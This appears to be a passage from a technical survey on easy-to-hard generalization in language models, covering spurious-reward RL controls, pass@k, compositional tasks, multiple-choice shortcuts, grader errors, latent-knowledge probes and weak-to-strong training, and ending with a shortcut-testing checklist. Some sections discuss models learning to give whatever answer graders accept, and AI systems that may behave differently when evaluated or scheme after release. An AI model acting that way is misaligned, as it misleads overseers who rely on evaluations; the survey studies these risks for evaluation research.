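The most surprising control results come from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. The last column shows each gain divided by the gain from correct rewards. This ratio is what SGR would be if that arm replaced easy training.

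| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 100% |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 74% |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 47% |

A coin toss therefore gives an SGR of 74%, which is within the range of 70% to 100% that Hase and colleagues reported for easy data. This shows that an SGR that high is possible without any information about which answers are right. The tests and training methods differ, so their result may still be meaningful.

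Shao and colleagues chose questions on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Such answers often follow sensible-looking work, so rewarding them still provides some information, which makes the coin toss the cleaner control.

The effect depended heavily on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, each substitute reward changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly worked better. Contamination of MATH-500 is one likely reason for the contrast.

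Shao and colleagues also point to the Qwen model's habit of reasoning by writing computer code that it can't run. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, against 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share with code to over 90%. This shift can't fully explain the gain from random rewards, though. If the model had used code every time and each kind of answer had stayed as accurate as before, its score would have risen by 11.5 points to 60.9%, but random rewards raised it by almost twice as much.

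GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update can change the probability of each token. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 10% can rise only to 12%, while one at 90% can rise to 100%. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, holding that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, lists clipping, contamination and the starting model's strength as competing explanations and considers the question open, because the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

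Some of the gain may also come from underestimating the model's score before training. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models. They argue that training should at least beat adding a few solved examples to the prompt, which requires no training.

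In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to test for dormant ability. They used generated arithmetic problems and checkpoints (saved copies) of an OLMo model from different points in its original training. Two checkpoints with the same zero-shot accuracy, 3.5%, reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs when correct answers were rewarded. Models with the same zero-shot baseline can therefore have very different amounts of usable ability.

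In another experiment, two checkpoints trained on identical solutions with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint had already trained on 5 billion more tokens of selected, partly task-focused text. When the earlier checkpoint had written the solutions, it gained an average of 0.6 points over 16 runs, and the later one gained 4.5. Nearly all of the later checkpoint's average gain came from its best run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other fifteen averaged a gain of about 0.4 points. When the later checkpoint had written the solutions, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one 13.7.

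The dependence on lucky runs weakens the test, because experimenters can identify the best run only by grading its answers. Grading brings back the information about correctness that random rewards were meant to remove. Experimenters should therefore report the average of all random-reward runs, and preferably each run's result as well.

Mao and colleagues also ran an extreme version of the unrelated-data arm, in which they replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Under random rewards, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. In the best run, the instruction was therefore enough to produce the gain, even without a math problem.

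Comparing correct rewards with random ones can show that training brought out an ability the model already had, but it can't rule this out. Towards the end of pretraining, the OLMo model responded well to correct rewards and only weakly to random ones. It may have been learning something new, or correct rewards may have been better at bringing out an existing ability.

### Many attempts by the untrained model

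The fourth arm tests whether the untrained model ever succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The table gives invented success rates for four problems, before and after training.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
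| Problem A | 50% | 95% |
| Problem B | 10% | 60% |
| Problem C | 5% | 0% |
| Problem D | 2% | 0% |
| Average for one attempt (pass@1) | 17% | 39% |
| pass@128 | 98% | 50% |

Training more than doubled the average score, but it made no new problem solvable and put two out of reach.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each. The base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. This held across mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at k = 128 than its trained version. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning, as practiced then,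 made models more likely to find solutions they could already reach and taught no new reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Lucky guesses could produce the same curves, since a model with 128 attempts may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked by hand the grade-school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a harder competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to show much. The programming results are more convincing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

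Pass@k is useless on multiple-choice questions because random guessing among four options succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. The control therefore can't show whether the ability was newly learned in the ARC and MMLU results, which provide most of the original evidence for easy-to-hard generalization. It needs tasks whose answers are numbers, programs or proofs.

Even where pass@k works, it only helps to establish where an ability came from and doesn't measure the value of training. A supervisor who can't grade answers to hard tasks can't pick a good answer out of 128, so raising the single-attempt success rate from 2% to 90% is a large practical gain, even if pass@128 barely moves.

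### Tasks with a known history

Yue and colleagues used benchmarks in mathematics and programming, two subjects that pretraining covers heavily. A fairer test of new learning needs a task that can't have been in the model's training data. Researchers can invent such a task, or pretrain a small model themselves and control all of its training data. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* uses a simpler check and counts a task as unfamiliar if the model predicts the task's states worse than random guessing would.

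Generated tasks also let researchers increase difficulty gradually. Early studies by Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) used recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can run for longer on harder problems. Hase and colleagues note that this extra computation helped the networks solve problems with more steps than any in their training. Those networks started from random weights, so training could not have been eliciting an ability they already had.

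*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Yue and colleagues for language models. The paper uses invented functions that transform strings of text. One might reverse a string, for example, and another might double its first letter. After reinforcement learning, a model that already knew the separate functions could apply one to the output of another, including in pairs it hadn't practiced. It could also chain more than two functions. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these abilities.

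*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Its problems chain together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts substantially improved models that had already seen solved two-part chains, but produced no improvement in models that had seen only the separate calculations. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. One possible reason for the difference is that three parts were too many to start with, since GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails.

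In both studies, the training that worked included combined problems. Practice on separate skills transfers much less well. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. If easy tasks use one skill at a time and hard tasks use several at once, training on easy tasks gives the model no practice at combining skills, which is what the test measures.

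Models trained on some combinations of problems can generalize to combinations one step longer. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second needs the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on single problems, and a 14-billion-parameter model reached 80%, compared with 70%. This shows that training on pairs transfers to longer chains, but because the models had ordinary pretraining, it may have drawn out an ability they already had.

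In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They trained a 100-million-parameter model from scratch on generated word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the problem's known structure, which excludes lucky guesses. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on problems in four ranges of difficulty and measured pass@128.

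On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 both in that range and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The largest improvement was 42%. The paper concludes that training problems must lie at the edge of the model's competence, where it can solve some problems but not reliably. The "easy" training problems in a test of new learning should therefore be easier than the test problems but still difficult for the model.

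The new ability still depended on what the model had seen in pretraining. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When that share was zero or only 0.1%, the ability did not transfer to the second setting, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used it. When the share was 1%, consisting only of the simplest two-operation problems, the model could solve problems with up to 20 operations after reinforcement learning.

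*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides an independent kind of evidence, from a model that learned only to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. A related study, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), explains that because researchers know every basic rule in such a setting, they can check whether each step applies one rule, validly merges several, or is wrong. They can therefore see a new strategy in the model's work without inferring it from the final score.

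These studies make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning never adds ability. But they don't overturn Yue and colleagues' results on familiar mathematics and code, where the untrained models could already solve most of what the trained ones could. On generated arithmetic, Wu and colleagues found that with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version, while a Llama model didn't surpass its own. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that Qwen gained a new ability.

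### How far transfer reaches

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the two lowest difficulty levels of each problem type in their benchmark and tested it on higher ones. On logic-grid puzzles, it started at about 30% and gained 61 points at the training levels and 53 at harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the training levels and only 8 at harder ones.

For greatest common divisors, transfer almost stopped after one level. Accuracy on level 3 rose from 6% to 10%, but accuracy on level 5 stayed at 3%. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training data didn't improve accuracy on level 5, so distance from the training data was evidently not the only limit.

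Deduction problems give a finer scale. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on generated word problems that take one to five steps of inference. They then tested the models on problems that take up to 18 steps. The table gives accuracy before and after training.

| Model | 5 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps | 10 steps | 11 to 18 steps |
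|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 39% → 90% | 16% → 87% | 18% → 71% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 75% → 98% | 70% → 98% | 59% → 95% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 66% → 80% | 59% → 81% | 41% → 60% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98% → 98% | 94% → 95% | 89% → 93% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% |

The smaller Llama model lost most of its accuracy on problems longer than ten steps, which is twice the length of the longest training problem. The larger one still got 87% right on problems up to 3.6 times as long as the longest in its training. How far transfer extends can therefore differ between models, even with the same task and training method.

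A model's score can fall on longer problems even if its method still works, because occasional mistakes add up over more steps. If every step is equally reliable and the model never recovers from a mistake, the larger Llama's 98% at five steps implies about 99.6% per step and 96% at ten steps. Its actual score of 94% is close to that, which fits a general method with occasional mistakes. The smaller Llama's 90% at five steps implies 97.9% per step and 81% at ten, but it scored 60%, so its individual steps must have become less reliable as the problems grew.

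Mordig and colleagues found that ordering training examples from easy to hard was no better than random order, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes lowered accuracy on longer problems below the zero-shot baseline, while reinforcement learning generally raised it.

The study has no elicitation arm, which it needs to interpret one of its other results. In a second type of problem, the model must combine a list of quantities in a single inference. The smaller Llama went from 2% to 93% on lists of eleven after training on lists of up to ten. A model of that size has probably seen plenty of addition, so much of this jump may come from getting it to work through the list carefully. Without pass@k for the untrained model, we can't tell how much of the ability is new.

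Test problems can differ from training problems in structure as well as length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. What the models learned carried over to larger sets of numbers and to expressions with new structures. The models learned balanced expressions such as (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak when the nesting was on the right, as in 2 × (3 + (4 − 1)). A test that breaks down results only by number of steps would average over this difference.

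In recent work, the systems that generalize to the longest tasks relative to their training are ones in which a language model is only one part. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model inside a harness, which is software that stores a long text and lets the model write code to split it up and send the pieces to other copies of itself. After training on short tasks, the system generalized to tasks 2 to 64 times longer, while the model without the harness improved less.

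A good harness gives the model a short, familiar piece of work in each call, so the system as a whole generalizes even though the model may never face a hard input. The comparison with the bare model is also uneven at the greatest lengths, where the text exceeded the model's normal input limit and the researchers had to extend that limit artificially. A report should therefore name the whole system it tested and not credit the result to the model alone.

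### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Making a generated task harder can also cause failures unrelated to reasoning. The best-known dispute over this concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested leading models of the time on four puzzles and found that their accuracy collapsed once the puzzles became complex enough. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

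*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions may not fit into a model's output. It estimated 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 disks about 82,000. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, even a perfect solver would appear unable to solve 13 disks. If the model repeats the whole list of moves at every step, the total grows with the square of the number of moves and exceeds the limit at seven disks. The comment originally estimated 5 tokens per move, but for a single list the correction changes the limit by only one disk.

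In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the boat's capacity. Six pairs therefore can't cross in a boat that holds three. The original experiments included unsolvable cases like this, so every model was bound to score zero on them.

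Puzzles of the same size can also differ in difficulty. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives the length of the shortest solution for each puzzle. At size 10, the Tower of Hanoi takes 1,023 moves, while Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, takes 120. A model that makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time would finish the Tower of Hanoi 36% of the time and Checkers Jumping 89%.

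These objections don't explain every collapse. Sun and colleagues checked that typical problems in their benchmark fit within the models' output limits, and still saw the accuracy of the leading models of early 2025 fall to near zero at the highest difficulty levels. One counting problem requires tracking only 36 distinct states, yet the tested models never solved problems at that level, however many attempts they had. Sun and colleagues also examined one model's wrong answers on problems that ask for the rank of a matrix. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the model's written reasoning to less than 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations became more accurate, so arithmetic errors weren't the main problem.

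An experimenter who raises the difficulty of a generated task can avoid the false collapses with little effort. They should use a solver to check that every instance has a solution, or accept "no solution" as the correct answer for instances that have none. They should also work out how many tokens the shortest complete answer needs, set the limit well above that to leave room for reasoning, and report how many answers hit the limit. If solutions are very long, the model can write a program that produces the moves, although this tests whether it knows the method, not whether it can carry out every step.

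## Finding shortcuts that easy training data cannot rule out

A model can learn something new from easy examples and still learn the wrong rule. Suppose we prompt a model with 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, then ask for 68 − 60. It will answer 8 if it does the arithmetic, but 4 if it has learned to add 1 to the previous answer. Both rules fit every solved example, and more examples in the same pattern wouldn't show which one the model is using.

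In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave longer prompts of this kind to saved copies of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The model got 81% of the questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining, so they did not reveal these swings.

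D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. These models can behave very differently on other kinds of data. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, can determine which of these models training produces.

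McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on the same data to judge whether one sentence implies another. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. They also tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which share all their words although neither implies the other. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Training only on easy questions can make underspecification worse, because it may leave out the questions on which two rules disagree.

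### Shortcuts that fail on hard questions and shortcuts that don't

Some shortcuts stop working when the questions get harder. Suppose the easy training set contains only sums without carrying, such as 23 + 45. A model could learn to add each column separately and never carry. It would then answer 62 for 27 + 45, when the correct answer is 72. An ordinary test on hard questions exposes this shortcut, because the model's score drops sharply.

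Other shortcuts work on both easy and hard questions, so a model that relies on them can appear to succeed on a hard test. Cues in multiple-choice options are the best-documented example. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The last column below estimates how many questions have a usable cue, on the simplifying assumption that the model either finds a reliable cue or guesses at random.

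| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only | Questions with a usable cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

Options written by language models seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro's developers used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the options from four to ten, and a model that saw only the options scored 61% on a version of MMLU written entirely by a language model. These figures show that the cues exist, but a model that also sees the question may not use them. Chandak and colleagues also didn't train on easy questions and test on hard ones, so their results don't show how well the cues carry over.

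Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the answer options without the questions for 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks: ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Seeing the question still helped a great deal on ARC and MMLU. But when answering SuperGPQA without reasoning first, three of the models did about as well from the options alone. Shortcuts may therefore account for more of the score on hard questions, like those in SuperGPQA, than on easy ones.

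A model that answers without seeing the question isn't always using a shortcut, because it may infer the question from the answer options, which takes some knowledge of the subject. Balepur and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they often tried to do this. When a model tried it on ARC and then picked the right option, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it picked a wrong option.

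Some successes relied on shallow cues, though. One question asks whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle best demonstrates an exothermic reaction. Given only the answer choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

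An experimenter can avoid these cues by leaving out the answer options, though any cues in the question itself would remain. Chandak and colleagues recommend having the model write its own answer and using a second model to compare it with the correct one. They tested this on the hardest MATH problems by measuring how well the resulting grades agreed with those of a reliable grading program, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Their method scored 0.97 even with a small model doing the comparison, while a multiple-choice version of the problems scored 0.26.

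### A worked example with conflict items

Suppose a hard test has 400 multiple-choice questions, and the longest option is correct in 280 of them. The other 120 are conflict items, because their longest option is wrong. Three models can get the same total score in very different ways:

| Model | 280 questions where the shortcut works | 120 conflict items | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the method, which is right 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |
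| Picks the longest option 40% of the time and otherwise uses the method | 82% | 42% | 70% |
| Always picks the longest option | 100% | 0% | 70% |

If a model follows the shortcut on a fraction r of questions and otherwise uses a method with accuracy a, it scores r + (1 − r)a where the shortcut works and (1 − r)a on conflict items, so r is the difference between the two scores. For the second model, the estimated r is 82 − 42 = 40%, with a margin of about ±10 points.

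The calculation assumes that the method is equally accurate on both groups. If the conflict items are harder for some other reason, a model that never uses the shortcut will also score lower on them. The safest solution is to make two versions of each question, one where the correct option is longest and one where a wrong option is longest.

Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) can fail to reveal a shortcut. Suppose the untrained model always uses the method and gets 60% right. Training on either easy or hard questions then teaches it to pick the longest option half the time. Either way, its total score rises to 65%, so SGR is 100%. The harm is visible in its accuracy on the conflict items, which falls from 60% to 30%. But SGR on those items is still 100%, because easy and hard training lower accuracy equally, making the ratio (30 − 60)/(30 − 60) = 1.

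### True answers and answers that graders accept

For supervision, the most important shortcut is to give whatever answer the graders would accept. On easy questions the graders accept the true answer, so easy training data fits both this shortcut and the rule of giving the true answer. On hard questions the graders make mistakes, and there the two rules give different answers. If the same graders write the answer key for the hard test, a model that learned the shortcut can score higher than one that gives the true answer.

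Suppose graders label 400 hard true-or-false questions and get 80 wrong. One model gives the true answer 90% of the time, and another gives the graders' answer 90% of the time.

| Model | Score on the graders' key | Score on the true key | True accuracy on the 80 mislabeled questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true answer | 74% | 90% | 90% |
| Gives the graders' answer | 90% | 74% | 10% |

Adding more questions with the same kind of answer key doesn't help. The 80 mislabeled questions are the conflict items, and finding them requires a more accurate source of answers than the graders.

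There is some reason to hope models will learn the true rule anyway. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) discusses the conjecture that pretraining gives a model a strong prior about what people intend, so the intended behavior may be a simpler way to fit the training data than the graders' errors. This is plausible when the errors are irregular, since no model can learn to reproduce random slips, but less so when they follow a simple bias that a model could easily learn, such as a preference for confident answers.

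*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives a case where easy training may teach a model the wrong thing. Developers might train a model to predict the results of safety experiments, hoping it will also predict whether an AI system will scheme against them after release. But the experiments only show how systems behave while someone is evaluating them. The paper recommends finding better ways to evaluate performance on the hard task, so that developers can check whether success on the easy task carries over to it.

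### Experiments that separate truth from other signals

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob. In the addition set, for example, the training answers for Bob marked a sum as correct only if its first digit was one too high.

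The researchers then trained linear probes on the models' internal activations for Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. The best type of probe averaged 0.79. The floor was 0.53, from probes trained on Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling was 0.87, from probes trained and tested on Alice's questions. The best probes recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, even though they were trained only on easy questions and tested while the model was giving wrong answers.

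The share of the gap recovered varied widely around the average, from 40% on a set of science questions to 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in. On two sets, the floor and ceiling were too close for the ratio to be meaningful. The best probes recovered 69% of the gap when the researchers fine-tuned all the models' weights, compared with 76% when they fine-tuned only a small set of added weights.

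This experiment doesn't exactly reproduce the problem with graders, because the training data had already ruled out Bob's errors. Alice's correct answers contradict Bob's rule even on easy questions. As the researchers point out, the data still left open whether the probe would find "the correct answer" or "what the model will output". Probes on the middle layers of the network mostly tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the output.

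*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several methods could tell correct from incorrect solutions to GSM8K problems, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. One method was a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and others used no labels. The paper made the test harder by adding a competing signal. In one version, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random.

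The character's opinion lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. The character backed the wrong solution about half the time, which implies a drop of more than 20 points on those items, unless the opinion also lowered accuracy when it was right. Adding punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the verb tense mostly changed it by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most prominent to the model.

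Results on political statements were worse. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the labels from nearly every method, including the easy-trained probe, matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The easy-trained probe did well at telling safe from malicious computer commands with a 70-billion-parameter model, scoring 0.87 on the same kind of scale, but scored only 0.67 with the smaller model. The study didn't test fine-tuning or let the models reason before answering, so the results may not apply to stronger training methods.

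Wen and colleagues tested whether language models can tell what is true from what only sounds true. The solved examples in their prompts were obvious, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The test claims were surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, or common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. This makes it an easy-to-hard test in which truth and plausibility conflict on every test item. Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during pretraining, so further training didn't reliably make the models better at choosing truth over plausibility.

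### What evidence from inside the model adds

A probe can show that a model represents the right answer even when it gives a wrong one. Mallen and colleagues note that a probe can be useful to a supervisor even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. They also trained a detector on activations from Alice's easy questions alone. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95, without training on any examples of untruthful answers. A supervisor could use such a detector to choose which answers to check, although a fixed name in the prompt is a much clearer signal than a real grader's bias would be.

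Probes don't solve underspecification, because a probe trained on easy questions can learn the same rules as a model trained on them. Training without labels doesn't avoid the problem either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method on pairs of poems, where the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method failed because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored those that mention the sun.

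Comparing the weights of several training runs can also reveal differences that ordinary scores don't show. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes research on the 100 BERT copies, which found that the copies that handled word order and the copies that relied on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. When the weights of a copy in one group are gradually changed into those of a copy in the other, the models in between do worse. An experimenter could use this to sort the copies into two groups, but would need conflict items to tell which group had learned the right rule.

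### When the training labels are wrong as well

Two 2025 studies tested weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels, under harder conditions than usual. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) used images with misleading backgrounds. In one dataset, land birds usually appear against land and water birds against water, and only 5% of the original training images break this pattern. The study varied the share of these minority images separately in the weak teacher's training data and in the images the teacher labeled for the student.

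Across four datasets, the student outperformed its teacher when both were trained on the original biased mix of images. Its advantage shrank as their mixes became more different, even when the change made the student's images more balanced. In the researchers' simplified theory, if the teacher and student represent the background very differently, the student's error from the background is proportional to the square of the difference between their minority shares. If the minority share is 40% for the teacher and 10% for the student, that square is (0.4 − 0.1)², or 0.09. The teacher's own error on a balanced test is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)², or 0.01. The student can then do worse than its teacher, however many labeled images it gets.

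Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a loss function that tolerates wrong labels, helped in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird images, it raised average accuracy by 7% in relative terms and accuracy on the worst group by 21%. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would therefore miss much of the improvement, and could miss much of the harm in the same way.

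Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained weak models on one kind of image and had them label another. The strong student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of artificial image corruption. The table shows accuracy on natural shifts and, in the last row, with no shift. Their improved method, RAVEN, uses three weak models and learns how much weight to give each one.

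| Images | Weak teacher | Student | Student with RAVEN | Student with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tumor tissue, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new time period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Ordinary photographs, no shift | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

RAVEN begins with images on which all the weak models agree, using them as easy examples. In a separate comparison, training on those images alone gave an average accuracy of 50.1%, against 49.8% for training on all the images. This is weak evidence in favor of easy data when the labels for harder examples are unreliable.

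Most of the damage in these studies comes from wrong labels, so easy-to-hard training avoids it as long as the easy labels are correct. The large gaps between the last two columns are a reason to prefer a few correct easy labels to many doubtful hard ones. But correct labels don't remove shortcuts. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the teacher learns from true labels with only random noise, and its error still grows with the square of the difference between the minority's share of the training data and its share of the test data.

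In an easy-to-hard test, conflict items correspond to the minority. If they make up 5% of the easy training questions and 50% of the hard test, the squared difference is 0.45², or about 0.20. Raising their training share to 25% reduces it to about 0.06. The theory describes an idealized regression problem, so these numbers are only a rough guide for language models.

### How to test for shortcuts

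1. List the suspected shortcuts before running the hard test. Likely candidates are the length and style of the options, shared wording, popular misconceptions and known biases of the graders. Reading a model's wrong answers on a small trial set will suggest others. The later steps can only rule out shortcuts on this list.

2. Run a baseline on partial input. Train a copy of the model on the options from the *easy* questions, without the questions themselves, and test it on the options from the *hard* ones. A score well above chance means that a cue carries over. To find individual suspect questions, *BenchMarker* (2026) uses a majority vote of three models that see only the options, because a single model gives noisier results. If the rule is to flag a four-option question whenever at least two of three models get it right, independent random guessing would flag about 16% of questions, so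 someone should read the flagged ones.

3. Build conflict items of matched difficulty, preferably as pairs that differ only in where the shortcut points. D'Amour and colleagues call tests on such matched sets contrastive evaluations. Use more than one dataset, because resistance to a shortcut often doesn't carry over. When Wen and colleagues reversed the labels in two sets of movie reviews, the correlation between a model's accuracy on one and on the other across pretraining was only 0.43.

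4. Check the graders. Have better-informed people, or the graders themselves with much more time, relabel a random sample of the hard questions. Then score the model separately on the questions where the two sets of labels differ. With 80 such questions, the margin of error is up to ±11 points.

5. Report accuracy for each group and draw attention to the worst one. Choose the groups beforehand and make them large enough, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If a model's true accuracy is 60% in each of eight groups of 50 questions, the worst group will score about 50% on average.

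6. Repeat the training with several random seeds and report the conflict-item score for every run. A single BERT copy from McCoy and colleagues' experiment could have scored anywhere from 0% to 66%.

7. If the model fails on conflict items, add some *easy* conflict items to the training data and run the test again with new hard ones. People can label these reliably, so this remedy is available even when nobody can grade the hard questions.

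## Testing whether correct answers survive rewording, new formats and easier versions

A model can pass every test described so far and still fail on a reworded version of a familiar problem. The hard questions in an easy-to-hard test usually have the same layout and style as the easy ones, so the score doesn't show how much the model depends on that layout and style.

### The same plans as text, graphs and code

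*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* provides the most direct evidence that a model can handle harder problems but not a new format. It uses planning problems in which some steps can happen at the same time. In one, making a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and combining and serving them takes 5. The shortest possible time is 35 minutes, because the dressing can be made at the same time as the salad.

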